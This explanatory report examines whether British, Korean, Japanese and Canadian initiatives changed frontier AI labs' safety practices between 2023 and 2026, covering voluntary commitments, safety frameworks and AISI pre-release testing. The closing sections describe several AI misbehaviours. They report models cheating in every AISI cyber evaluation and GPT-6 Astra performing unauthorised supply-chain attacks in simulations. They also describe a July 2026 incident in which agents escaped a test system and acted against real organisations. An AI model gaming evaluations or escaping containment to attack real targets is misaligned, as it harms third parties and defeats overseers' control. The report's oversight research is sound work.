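# Did British, Korean, Japanese and Canadian initiatives change what frontier AI labs do? The record from 2023 to 2026

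## The promises made from 2023 to 2026, and how to judge them

Between 2023 and 2026 the governments of Britain, South Korea, Japan and Canada tried to influence how a few companies build, test and release the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They held summits, drew up codes of conduct and set up public institutes to study and test models, and Japan and South Korea also passed laws. Most of the commitments they got from the companies were voluntary. A company might agree to publish a document or to check a model for dangerous abilities before offering it to customers, but no court could enforce the promise.

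Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, translate and answer questions. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Governments worry because a skill that helps a chemist or a programmer may also help someone make a weapon or break into a network. In 2023 the G7, a group of rich democracies, agreed on the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The risks it lists for testing include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that make copies of themselves.

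Nearly all the leading labs are American. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the US firms, and Meta and xAI are also American. Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but Google owns it. Most of the other frontier labs are Chinese. Britain, South Korea, Japan and Canada are middle powers, meaning influential states other than the United States and China. They have AI companies, such as Naver and Samsung in South Korea and Cohere in Canada, but these companies' models are not the ones that worry them most.

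### Why these governments could ask but rarely compel

Governments have the most power over firms headquartered in their own countries, and the diplomats who wrote the texts of this period accepted this. At the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments recognised a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries" (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023). Another sentence in *Safety Testing*, the chair's statement on the session, keeps governments responsible for protecting their citizens wherever companies deploy a model, but gives them no means of examining the model first.

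The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, take the same approach. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, under which companies take advice on their risk limits from their "home governments" as appropriate, and may share with them details too sensitive to publish. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. That is the United States for nine of the sixteen original signatories, and South Korea for Naver and Samsung. Britain is the home government of none, unless one counts Google's London subsidiary.

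A middle power can still put pressure on foreign firms by regulating what they offer its residents, as South Korea has done. Its AI Basic Act applies beyond the country's borders and allows for corrective orders and fines, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, which compares the Japanese, Korean and European laws. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, about 21,000 US dollars, while the European Union can fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. The Korean fine would be negligible for a frontier lab. Corrective orders could matter more, depending on how the ministry uses them.

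Japan's law is softer. Under the Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, business operators "shall cooperate" with government measures, while the Future of Privacy Forum, working from a machine translation, describes a duty only to "endeavor to cooperate". The difference matters little in practice because the law contains no penalties. The government can give guidance and, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, publish the name of a business that violates its obligations.

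Canada launched a voluntary code for generative AI in 2023, ahead of a planned AI law. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) called the code a "critical bridge" to that law, but the bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The code was still in place in July 2026, when an entry in the OECD's policy database (2026) described it as a voluntary commitment.

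### The initiatives in order

Some of these texts contain promises by named companies, and others contain only requests. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (European Commission, 2023), dated 30 October 2023, is mostly a request. In it, the G7 governments "call on" organisations to follow eleven actions. The wording varies between "should", "are encouraged to" and "commit to", and the code doesn't list any organisations that made the commitment. Named companies made promises later, when the OECD (2025) opened a framework for reporting on the code and thirteen companies pledged to file reports.

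| Date | Initiative | Addressees | Request | Legal force | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2023 | Canadian voluntary code | Organisations that develop or manage advanced generative AI | Assess and reduce risks, test systems, publish information about them | Voluntary | Government of Canada |
| 30 October 2023 | Hiroshima code of conduct | Developers of the most advanced AI systems | Eleven actions, including testing, security and public reports on capabilities and limits | Voluntary guidance | Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
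| 2 November 2023 | Bletchley summit, session on testing | The labs present, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | Work with governments on testing the next generation of models | None; a "shared ambition" | UK government |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Sixteen companies at first | Publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and stay within its limits | Voluntary | AGORA |
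| 7 February 2025 | Hiroshima reporting framework | Developers of advanced AI; thirteen pledged at launch | File comparable reports on risk management, the first by 15 April 2025 | Voluntary | OECD |
| 28 May 2025 (passed); 4 June 2025 (mostly in force) | Japan's AI law | Businesses that develop, offer or use AI | Cooperate with government measures | Statute without penalties | Japan's Cabinet Office |
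| 26 December 2024 (passed); 22 January 2026 (in force) | South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI developers and deployers, some of them abroad | Manage risks and keep human oversight of "high-impact" systems; tell users when they are dealing with generative AI | Binding, with orders and small fines | Future of Privacy Forum |

The Seoul commitments centre on safety frameworks. A safety framework is a document in which a company publishes the severe risks it tests for, the level of danger at which it must act (the risk threshold), and what it will do once that level is reached.

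Two of the lists of companies have since grown. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined the Seoul signatories in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). The Hiroshima framework had pledges from more than 50 companies by May 2026, when the OECD issued a simpler version aimed at smaller firms (OECD, 2026).

Signatory counts can mislead, though. Canada's code had 46 signatories after six joined in March 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025). The list kept by the responsible ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), includes banks, software firms, research institutes and a Quebec regulator of estate agents, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. Meta and xAI were also not among the thirteen companies that first pledged Hiroshima reports. A company that never signed has broken no promise,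 so non-signers should be recorded separately from the verdicts on companies that signed.

### Four verdicts

The closest existing model for judging such promises comes from the United States. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator that a document showed the company had met. The average score was 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

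On the security of model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy, eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. That zero is hard to read. A company may have no safeguards, or it may have good ones and prefer not to describe them to thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and defend their method on the ground that firms making public promises should disclose how they meet them. That is fair as a standard of transparency, but it merges a broken promise with an invisible one. Four verdicts keep them apart:

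- Kept: the company did what the text describes, by the date in the text if there is one, and public evidence shows it.
- Partly kept: the company did some of it, or did all of it late.
- Not kept: the time for doing it has passed, and public evidence shows that the company did not do it.
- Cannot be checked: outsiders have no adequate means of telling whether the company did it.

Whether a company's silence shows that it broke a promise depends on what it promised. A company that promised to publish a safety framework has broken that promise if no framework is public after the deadline. But a company that promised to guard its model weights against insiders could have kept its promise without publicly describing its safeguards.

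The most drastic Seoul commitment is hard to check. Companies agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, but each company sets its own thresholds and assesses its own models against them. Unless a company reports a breach or an outside tester finds one, nobody can tell whether it would stop.

The Seoul commitments are also loosely worded. Several apply only "as appropriate", and companies may withhold information whose release would increase risk or disclose commercial secrets to a disproportionate degree. The commitments cover only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a firm somewhat behind the leaders could argue that they do not apply to it. Companies may also change their approach if they explain the change publicly, so a company that weakens its framework and gives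 its reasons has not broken that part of the text.

Sometimes it is unclear what was promised. Ministers told the UK Parliament that companies at Bletchley had committed to work with Britain's new AI Safety Institute (AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute) to allow testing before release. The chair's statement records only that companies and governments there "recognised the importance" of collaborating on testing, and no company agreed in it to hand over a model. A lab that later refused access would have broken its word only if the ministers' account is right. The chair's statement is the better standard for judging the labs because it is a published record of a session they took part in, though they may well have given stronger assurances in private.

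### Keeping a promise, changing course and being made to change

Suppose Larkfield, an invented company, trains large AI models. In March its safety staff finish drafting a document about the risks they test for, and the board schedules it for publication in September. In May a government invites Larkfield to sign a pledge to publish such a document by the following February. Larkfield signs, a minister announces a success, and Larkfield publishes the document in September, as planned.

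Larkfield has kept its promise five months early by publishing a kind of document it had never published before. But the pledge did not cause the publication, because the document would have come out in September anyway. Showing whether the government made a difference requires comparing what a company did with what it would have done without the initiative, which is called the counterfactual.

A lab's record of keeping promises can differ in other ways from how much those promises changed what it did. If Larkfield had published its document a year earlier, signing would have committed it to nothing new, and it would still have a perfect record. If the pledge called for explicit risk thresholds and the staff added a chapter on them, the government would have caused only that chapter. Suppose a rival, Brackwell, had no draft and no plans for one, then signed the same pledge and published a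 thin document three months late. Brackwell would have a worse record than Larkfield, even though the government had more influence on what it did. A table of kept and broken promises would wrongly suggest that the government had influenced Larkfield more.

The Seoul commitments include a good deal that companies were already doing. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, says companies would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already". In the same release, OpenAI's Anna Makanju pointed to the Preparedness Framework that her company had "adopted last year". OpenAI may have needed to revise that framework to meet every point in the Seoul text, but the Seoul commitments did not prompt the company to start writing it.

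The signatories also affirmed eight "current best practices", from red-teaming (attacking their own models to find flaws) to research on societal risks. These match the eight White House commitments of 2023 one for one. Nine of the sixteen companies had already made those commitments, so for them the new part was the framework, with its thresholds and deadline.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing for its minister, says that officials developed Canada's code "in close collaboration with industry". That collaboration probably made the code more practical, but it also makes it more likely that signatories were agreeing to things they already did.

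Still, government initiatives may have prompted a draft that predates the pledge. OpenAI adopted its framework before Seoul, but in the same year that Britain asked the labs to publish their safety policies. Firms also hear about pledges long before ministers announce them, and may start writing early to have something ready. In Larkfield's case, it would help to know why the safety staff began the draft.

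## Britain's 2023 request that labs publish their safety policies

In September 2023, ahead of the Bletchley summit, which opened on 1 November, Britain's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies. Six companies answered publicly on 27 October, and the government published a paper the same day describing what good policies might contain. The request could plausibly have prompted labs to write such documents, since OpenAI published its safety framework less than eight weeks after those answers, but it is a much weaker explanation for Anthropic's policy, which came out on 19 September.

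### What Britain asked for

The request covered nine areas of practice. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (27 October 2023) noted that many leading companies had already committed to six of them that July in their promises to the White House. These were testing and red-teaming models, sharing information about them, protecting model weights, taking reports of vulnerabilities from outsiders, labelling AI-generated material, and researching AI's risks. The government added monitoring for misuse and checks on training data. The ninth area was "responsible capability scaling".

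Responsible capability scaling means deciding in advance how safeguards will tighten as models improve. A lab might decide, for example, to test stronger protections before releasing any model that could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Officials recommended seven practices. Labs should define risk thresholds through specific, testable observations, so that people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. They should tell the government when a model reaches a threshold, and again before they release it. They should prepare to pause a training run, and warn customers that they might have to cut access to a model already on sale. The officials admitted that no fixed set of tests was likely to detect every risk reliably, and suggested setting thresholds low enough to leave a margin.

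On testing, they recommended that outside evaluators get enough time to do the work, as well as copies of the model without its safeguards.

None of this was binding. Officials described the paper as a "potential menu" for a very small number of organisations, and wrote that nobody should read it as government policy that companies must carry out.

### What the companies published

The UK Government's press release of 27 October 2023, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, named Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Inflection, a start-up building a personal chatbot, joined the list later. The summit website, the UK Government's *Policy Updates* (2023), linked to answers from all seven under each of the nine headings. Ministers named the same seven in a statement to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 9th November 2023* (2023).

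Some companies had finished their answers well before the release. According to Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023), the company also sent its answers in a letter dated 5 October. Google DeepMind (2023) wrote that the September request covered seven areas, while Anthropic and the government counted nine. Google DeepMind's answer nevertheless covers all nine.

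Mistral AI and xAI took part in the summit session on testing but are on neither list. The government wrote only that it had approached "several" companies. Because it is unclear whether these two were among them, they get no verdict here.

All seven companies that answered had made the White House commitments in July, and much of what they wrote reported progress on them. Microsoft's *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023) shows this most clearly. It highlighted five areas of progress, including a larger team for attacking the company's own models and automatic labels on pictures from Bing Image Creator, and tied each to a White House commitment. Microsoft (2023) had already promised in July to test for dangerous capabilities and to share summaries of the results. Meta (2023) also presented its answer as following the White House commitments. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) mostly described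 the testing, security and documentation of its cloud division's existing AI services.

OpenAI (2023) gave more technical detail, though much of it was about work it had done months earlier. For example, before releasing GPT-4, it had asked outside experts to test whether the model could help people acquire chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They found that GPT-4 alone was not enough to acquire them, but in some cases it shortened the research by several hours compared with a search engine. Google DeepMind told the government that many of its questions concerned processes "already embedded across our entire organisation", such as an internal review council that had met for more than five years.

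Capability scaling was the area where the request could draw out something new, since the White House commitments did not cover it. Four companies' answers can be compared closely:

- Anthropic had a finished policy. In Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* it summarised the document it had published on 19 September and added nothing of substance.
- OpenAI was developing a framework to cover cyberattacks, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and models acting autonomously. It had not yet published any thresholds.
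- Google DeepMind was "exploring" a scheme in some detail. It would sort each model into a risk category before training, by comparing its expected performance with that of similar models. Staff would watch during training for a model that outperformed the prediction, then apply the safeguards for its category, and only an expert committee could relax them.
- Microsoft referred readers to OpenAI's unfinished policy, and described a review board that the two companies ran together.

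Strictly speaking, these answers contain very few new commitments. OpenAI's statement that it was writing a framework comes closest, because outsiders could later check whether one appeared. Google DeepMind was more specific about the mechanism, but it said only that it was exploring a scheme, not that it would adopt one. Ministers seem to have taken a similar view, telling Parliament that the answers formalised the companies' own positions.

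### Scores and verdicts

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored the first six answers within days. A group of 15 academics, regulation experts and technical researchers compared each answer with the 42 practices in the British paper. They gave two points for each practice the answer met, one for each it might have met, and none for each it failed to meet, for a maximum of 84. At least two people checked every score.

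Anthropic scored highest, at 82%. The reviewers gave it credit as the only company to have published a scaling policy, but took points off because it had apparently read the question about training data as a question about users' data. Meta scored lowest, at 48%, slightly below the 50% a company would have received if every answer had earned a "maybe". It lost the most points on protecting model weights and monitoring misuse, which the reviewers connected to its support for open release, where anyone can download a model and run it without the developer being able to monitor its use.

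The order in the middle of the ranking means little, because Google DeepMind and Microsoft scored 75% and OpenAI 74%, a gap of one point out of 84. Microsoft tied for second place without a scaling policy, partly because capability scaling made up only seven of the 42 practices. The reviewers treated all 42 as things the companies should be doing, although the officials who compiled the list had declined to recommend any particular combination. A careful firm that wrote a short answer would also lose points, as it would under Wang and colleagues' scoring of the White House commitments. Amazon may have lost points this way, since the reviewers found its answer quite short.

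No company had promised Britain anything before answering its request. The verdicts below are therefore based on how well each answer met Britain's request for a policy in each of the nine areas.

| Company | Basis for the verdict | Score from Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Answered in all nine areas, with a published scaling policy | 82% | Kept |
| Google DeepMind | Scaling scheme still at the stage of exploration | 75% | Partly kept |
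| Microsoft | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy | 75% | Partly kept |
| OpenAI | Scaling framework still in development | 74% | Partly kept |
| Amazon | No scaling policy; little on sharing information with governments | 58% | Partly kept |
| Meta | No scaling policy; weak on protecting weights and monitoring misuse | 48% | Partly kept |
| Inflection | Missed the joint publication on 27 October | None | Partly kept |

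The verdict on Inflection is the least certain. If the real deadline was the summit, and Inflection had published its response by then, it deserves a "kept" for publishing on time, though nobody in the review group assessed what it wrote.

These documents are now only of historical interest. The British paper never had legal force, and companies have since written new policies, including Microsoft's (2026) and OpenAI's, both titled *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI wrote its framework to cover its duties under California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act.

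### Where the idea of capability thresholds came from

Part of the idea predates the 2023 documents. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Any model that crossed an agreed capability threshold had to be reviewed before release, and GPT-4 was the first to cross one. But the board ruled only on release, not on whether to train a model, and OpenAI said only that the board had "some of the features" of a responsible scaling policy.

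The fuller version came from evaluators at ARC Evals, a group within the non-profit Alignment Research Center that tested models for dangerous abilities. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave the centre early access to check whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The centre found early versions ineffective at this. In 2023 ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano were developing what they called a responsible scaling policy. Anthropic (2023) wrote that it had designed its policy "in the spirit of" that work, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice.

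Anthropic's policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. It placed its models of the time at level 2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were not reliable enough for these to matter. A model reaches level 3 if it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows early signs of being able to replicate itself. The test for self-replication was a 50% success rate on a list of tasks that Anthropic drew up in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals. Before training a level 3 model, the company needed security strong enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal the weights. Before releasing one, it had to have experts attack the model and find no risk of catastrophe. Anthropic committed to pause training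 or delay release if its safety work fell behind. By its own account, most of its level 2 promises overlapped with the White House commitments, so the new parts were level 3 and the promise to pause.

Britain seems to have had little influence on this policy. Anthropic credited "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, the EU and the US, alongside the evaluators. In its answer to Britain, it wrote that it was heartened by the government's support for capability scaling, that it agreed such protocols were key, and that "this" had motivated its policy. "This" could refer to the British support, but it more naturally refers to Anthropic's own view that the protocols were key. The timing also counts against the request as a cause, since Donelan wrote in September and Anthropic had at most 18 days between receiving the request and publishing a policy with its own test tasks and security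 plans. Earlier conversations with British officials may have mattered more, but they would have left little public record.

There is better evidence that the British government borrowed from the labs and evaluators. In the October press release, officials called capability scaling something that several companies were "already putting into action", and in the paper they wrote that they had consolidated ideas from companies, academics and civil society. Their term differs by one word from the one Anthropic and ARC Evals were using. Both approaches also set thresholds in advance, attach safeguards to each, and require a pause if the safeguards are not ready. This doesn't prove that officials took the idea from Anthropic's document, since they could have got it from ARC Evals. Anthropic did want governments to take up the idea. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a speech about the company's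 policy at Bletchley, and Anthropic afterwards described it as a possible prototype for regulation.

British officials also added to what they borrowed from the companies. *Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, compared the British guidance with Anthropic's policy, which it called the original example of its kind. According to a summary from their think tank, IAPS, one of its main recommendations was that Anthropic and other companies should define risk thresholds that others can verify, which was much the same as what the British paper had asked for. Stilgoe, a critic of the whole approach, argued in *Figuring on Biggering*, written in the week of the summit, that capability scaling could not be trusted to produce an honest assessment of AI risk. His objection has some weight, because the government was asking companies to meet a standard that it had partly taken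 from them.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), the 27-page document committed OpenAI to score each risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below, and would stop developing a model if it could not bring the risk below critical. It already knew the evaluators' idea well, and had told Britain in its answer that it preferred a different name because capability can jump without any great increase in scale.

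The British request's effect on OpenAI is uncertain. The company was already developing its framework when it answered in October, and its joint board with Microsoft had given it a starting point independent of Britain. The summit did give OpenAI a reason to announce the work, which would have made the plan awkward to drop. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) doesn't settle the matter, because it lists the framework as progress on both the Bletchley and Seoul commitments, though only Bletchley came before the framework.

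## British testing of models before release, 2023 to August 2026

Britain asked labs both to publish policies and to let officials examine unreleased models, which was a much larger concession. On 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley summit, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that companies had agreed to work with governments on testing new models before release. The text the companies had agreed to was weaker than his announcement, and a second lab handed over an unreleased model only in June 2024. By 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and OpenAI and Anthropic both credited government testers with helping to strengthen their safeguards.

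### The wording agreed at Bletchley

The agreed text is the chair's statement on the testing session, which the UK government published the same day. In it, the leaders of ten countries, the EU and ten companies recognised the importance of bringing together governments and AI developers in their countries to collaborate on testing the next generation of AI models for risks to national security, safety and society. They agreed that governments' tests should take place both before and after release, and expressed a "shared ambition" to put this into practice. The text does not specify which models a company would hand over, how long before release, or what it would do about a bad result.

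Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called this a "landmark agreement" on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". According to City AM's *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak*, he also described monitoring models during training. The chair's statement doesn't mention training. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) includes comments from two lab chiefs, neither of whom promised any access in them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was "excited" about the new institute, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic looked forward to "partnering closely" with it.

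Most of the press repeated the prime minister's account. NDTV's *At UK's AI Summit Developers, Governments Agree On Testing To Manage Risks* (2023) reported that leading developers had agreed to work with governments to test new models before release. The law firm Pinsent Masons went further in *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, writing that government officials "will" examine the models and that agencies in ten countries and the EU would run the tests. It listed nine companies, not including xAI, while UKTN (2023) included xAI among the firms that Sunak said had granted privileged access. UKTN also noted that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

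Three labs had made a firmer promise before the summit. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street in May 2023, and that each agreed to let British officials test new models before release. In June he announced that the three had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". Officials had negotiated that wording with the labs, but not the technical details. The word "priority" is loose, since a lab could meet it by giving Britain a model after release but ahead of other outside researchers. Even so, the commitment is a better basis for judging the three labs than the Bletchley text, because it covers access to models and the labs helped negotiate its wording.

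### Getting access, 2023 to 2024

After the June announcement, a small team in Downing Street had to work out what "access" meant. TIME reported that the government first asked for model weights, which would have let it study the networks' internal workings as well as question the models. The labs refused, partly because giving their weights to one government would lead others to ask for them. Officials then concluded that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, dropped the request, and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

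Testing through a lab's own computers also meant that its employees might watch. Some researchers worried that a company could then adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass the test. As a compromise, the labs agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. AISI uses harmless substitutes instead. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, gave the example of asking about a harmless virus, reasoning that a model able to give detailed advice on it could do the same for a dangerous one.

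The institute had begun testing models before release by 5 February 2024, according to UK AISI's running list of publications, *Updates on AISI's work*. China Daily, relaying a Financial Times report from that month, quoted unnamed sources close to the AI companies who said that no law required the companies to change or delay a product because of AISI's tests. The sources also wanted the institute to work faster. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, replied that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". The government told the Financial Times that it "would expect" developers to act before launch if testers found risks, a remark reproduced in MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*.

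In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the labs were not giving AISI access to models before release. According to a newsletter summary by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, only Google DeepMind had done so, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most capable publicly available model, without giving AISI any time to test it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Others at the labs raised concerns about leaks of trade secrets and delays to launches.

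A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should have to comply only with American rules. The Bletchley text partly supports this, because it brings governments together with companies developing AI "within their countries", which for Meta mainly means the United States. The text does not support Sunak's account that every company in the room had agreed to deepen Britain's access.

Readers of the newsletter disputed whether the labs had broken a promise. One suspected that the "agreement" was only the vague text of the testing session. The newsletter replied that the labs had not denied making a commitment when Politico asked them, and concluded that they had probably broken the spirit of an informal agreement but no specific written commitment. Sunak's June 2023 announcement strengthens the case against OpenAI and Anthropic, but not against Meta, which was not one of the three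 labs he named.

Anthropic changed course soon after. When it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it disclosed that AISI had tested a "near-final" version and had shared its results with the American institute. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called this a "rare move" and understood that only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had supplied models up to then. A forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argued that AISI had probably received only the shallowest access, since Anthropic would have mentioned anything better. That is an inference from silence, but the worry is reasonable because users have months to find abilities that testers with limited access and little time may miss.

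The British and American governments signed a memorandum on 1 April 2024 under which they would develop tests together, according to the UK government's *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024). In August the American institute signed its own access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which could explain both companies' cooperation from then on, rather than British efforts. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October and OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December.

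### What a test consists of

To find out what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, testers need a version with few safeguards or none. They need a version with the same safeguards that customers will face to test how hard those are to get past. The version a lab provides therefore limits what testers can learn.

The fullest public account of a test is the joint report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). OpenAI gave the institutes an early version without all the safeguards planned for the public model. This version had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers, so the testers adapted their software to help it recover from errors. Each institute ran its own tests of cyberattacks and of software and AI development, and the US institute also ran tests in biology. Staff first tried their tests on a small set of tasks, read the results, fixed the faults they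 found in the set-up and ran the full set. They then made more corrections and ran everything again.

For the cyber tests AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them privately developed so that the model was less likely to have seen the solutions in training. It measured the share of challenges that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. At the level of a technically skilled non-expert, o1 solved 79% and the best comparison model solved 90%. At the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, both solved 46%. o1 looked like an advance only in the American tests, which used 40 public challenges and had it ahead by 45% to 35%. The testers cautioned that a version better at using tools might score higher.

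The report mentions only "a limited period of access" and doesn't give the number of days. Time matters because testers learn to get more out of a model as they go, and the institutes warned that users would probably find techniques the testers had missed. Spending matters too. The institutes spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and in 2026 UK AISI reported that giving a model more computing power changes its measured ability. In July 2026 it also reported that it had found models cheating in every one of its cyber evaluations, which makes high scores harder to interpret.

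Companies see the results before the public does. The institutes shared their initial findings with OpenAI before it released o1, and according to NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US institute, they did the same with Anthropic before the release of the upgraded Claude. AISI published its post on o1 thirteen days after release and its post on the upgraded Claude four weeks after. It often publishes nothing. According to TIME, it also often does not disclose whether companies acted on its findings, for reasons of security and intellectual property.

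The company alone decides on release. In the o1 report, the two institutes told readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or suitable for release. Irving told TIME that the science was not strong enough to rule out all risks. He thought some of the experiments that would give more confidence could be done only inside the labs, at least with the access AISI then had, and he did not rule out asking for model weights again.

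### Wider access, and the models of 2025 and 2026

Access became deeper and more regular in 2025. Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that the relationship had begun with consultations and grown into an ongoing partnership, with access to its systems at several stages of development. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported the same change at OpenAI, where British testers worked on the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI CAISI UK AISI partnership strengthens AI security through joint red teaming*, the testers received unreleased prototypes of safeguards, versions of models without certain guardrails, and a view of OpenAI's internal monitoring. This was much more access than a chat interface gives, but it did not include the model weights, which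 Britain had asked for in 2023.

UK AISI announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind on 11 December 2025, and on 5 May 2026 a partnership with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. *Britain sets AI safety standards*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, says OpenAI and Anthropic have also reached agreements with the institute and shared models for evaluation before release. None of these agreements gives AISI a legal right to a model, and British access to new models temporarily lapsed in September 2026.

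The two best-known tests of 2026 were of cyber abilities. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. As summarised in AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI found that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulation of an attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulations.

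OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software or suppliers that a target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's monitoring picked up data leaving one of its cyber test systems through a network that hides the origin of traffic. AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations, which the testers had not sanctioned. AISI's incident report said that it had given the models access to the open internet and that, as a "trusted testing partner", it can disable the filters developers use to block dangerous behaviour, to see what a model can do. AISI later identified Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the model behind one unsanctioned supply-chain attack. OpenAI separately disclosed that its own models had reached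 the public internet during outside evaluations, including AISI's. AISI has since changed its security arrangements. The incident matters for access as well as safety, because a lab that lends out a model without safeguards has to trust the tester to contain it.

### Which models AISI did and did not test

The public record of testing has large gaps. Hersey (2024) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that AISI had tested 16 models by November 2024. TIME could confirm that at least three were frontier models tested before their public launch. AISI also tests models that are already public, which does not require the developer's cooperation. These include open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download.

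| Model | Release | What AISI is known to have done |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | Early 2024 | Tested it before release and found no significant new risks, according to people who spoke to TIME |
| Claude 3 (Anthropic) | March 2024 | Had no chance to test it before release |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | Tested a near-final version |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | October 2024 | Tested it before release, with the US institute |
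| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Tested an early version, with the US institute |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 2025 | Attacked their safeguards between May and August |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | Tested a pre-release version for behaviour that departs from its developers' intentions |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | November 2025 | Received access before release |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | Tested cyber abilities; unclear whether before the announcement |
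| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Spring 2026 | Tested cyber abilities; unclear whether before release |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Tested it in simulated attacks; unclear whether before release |

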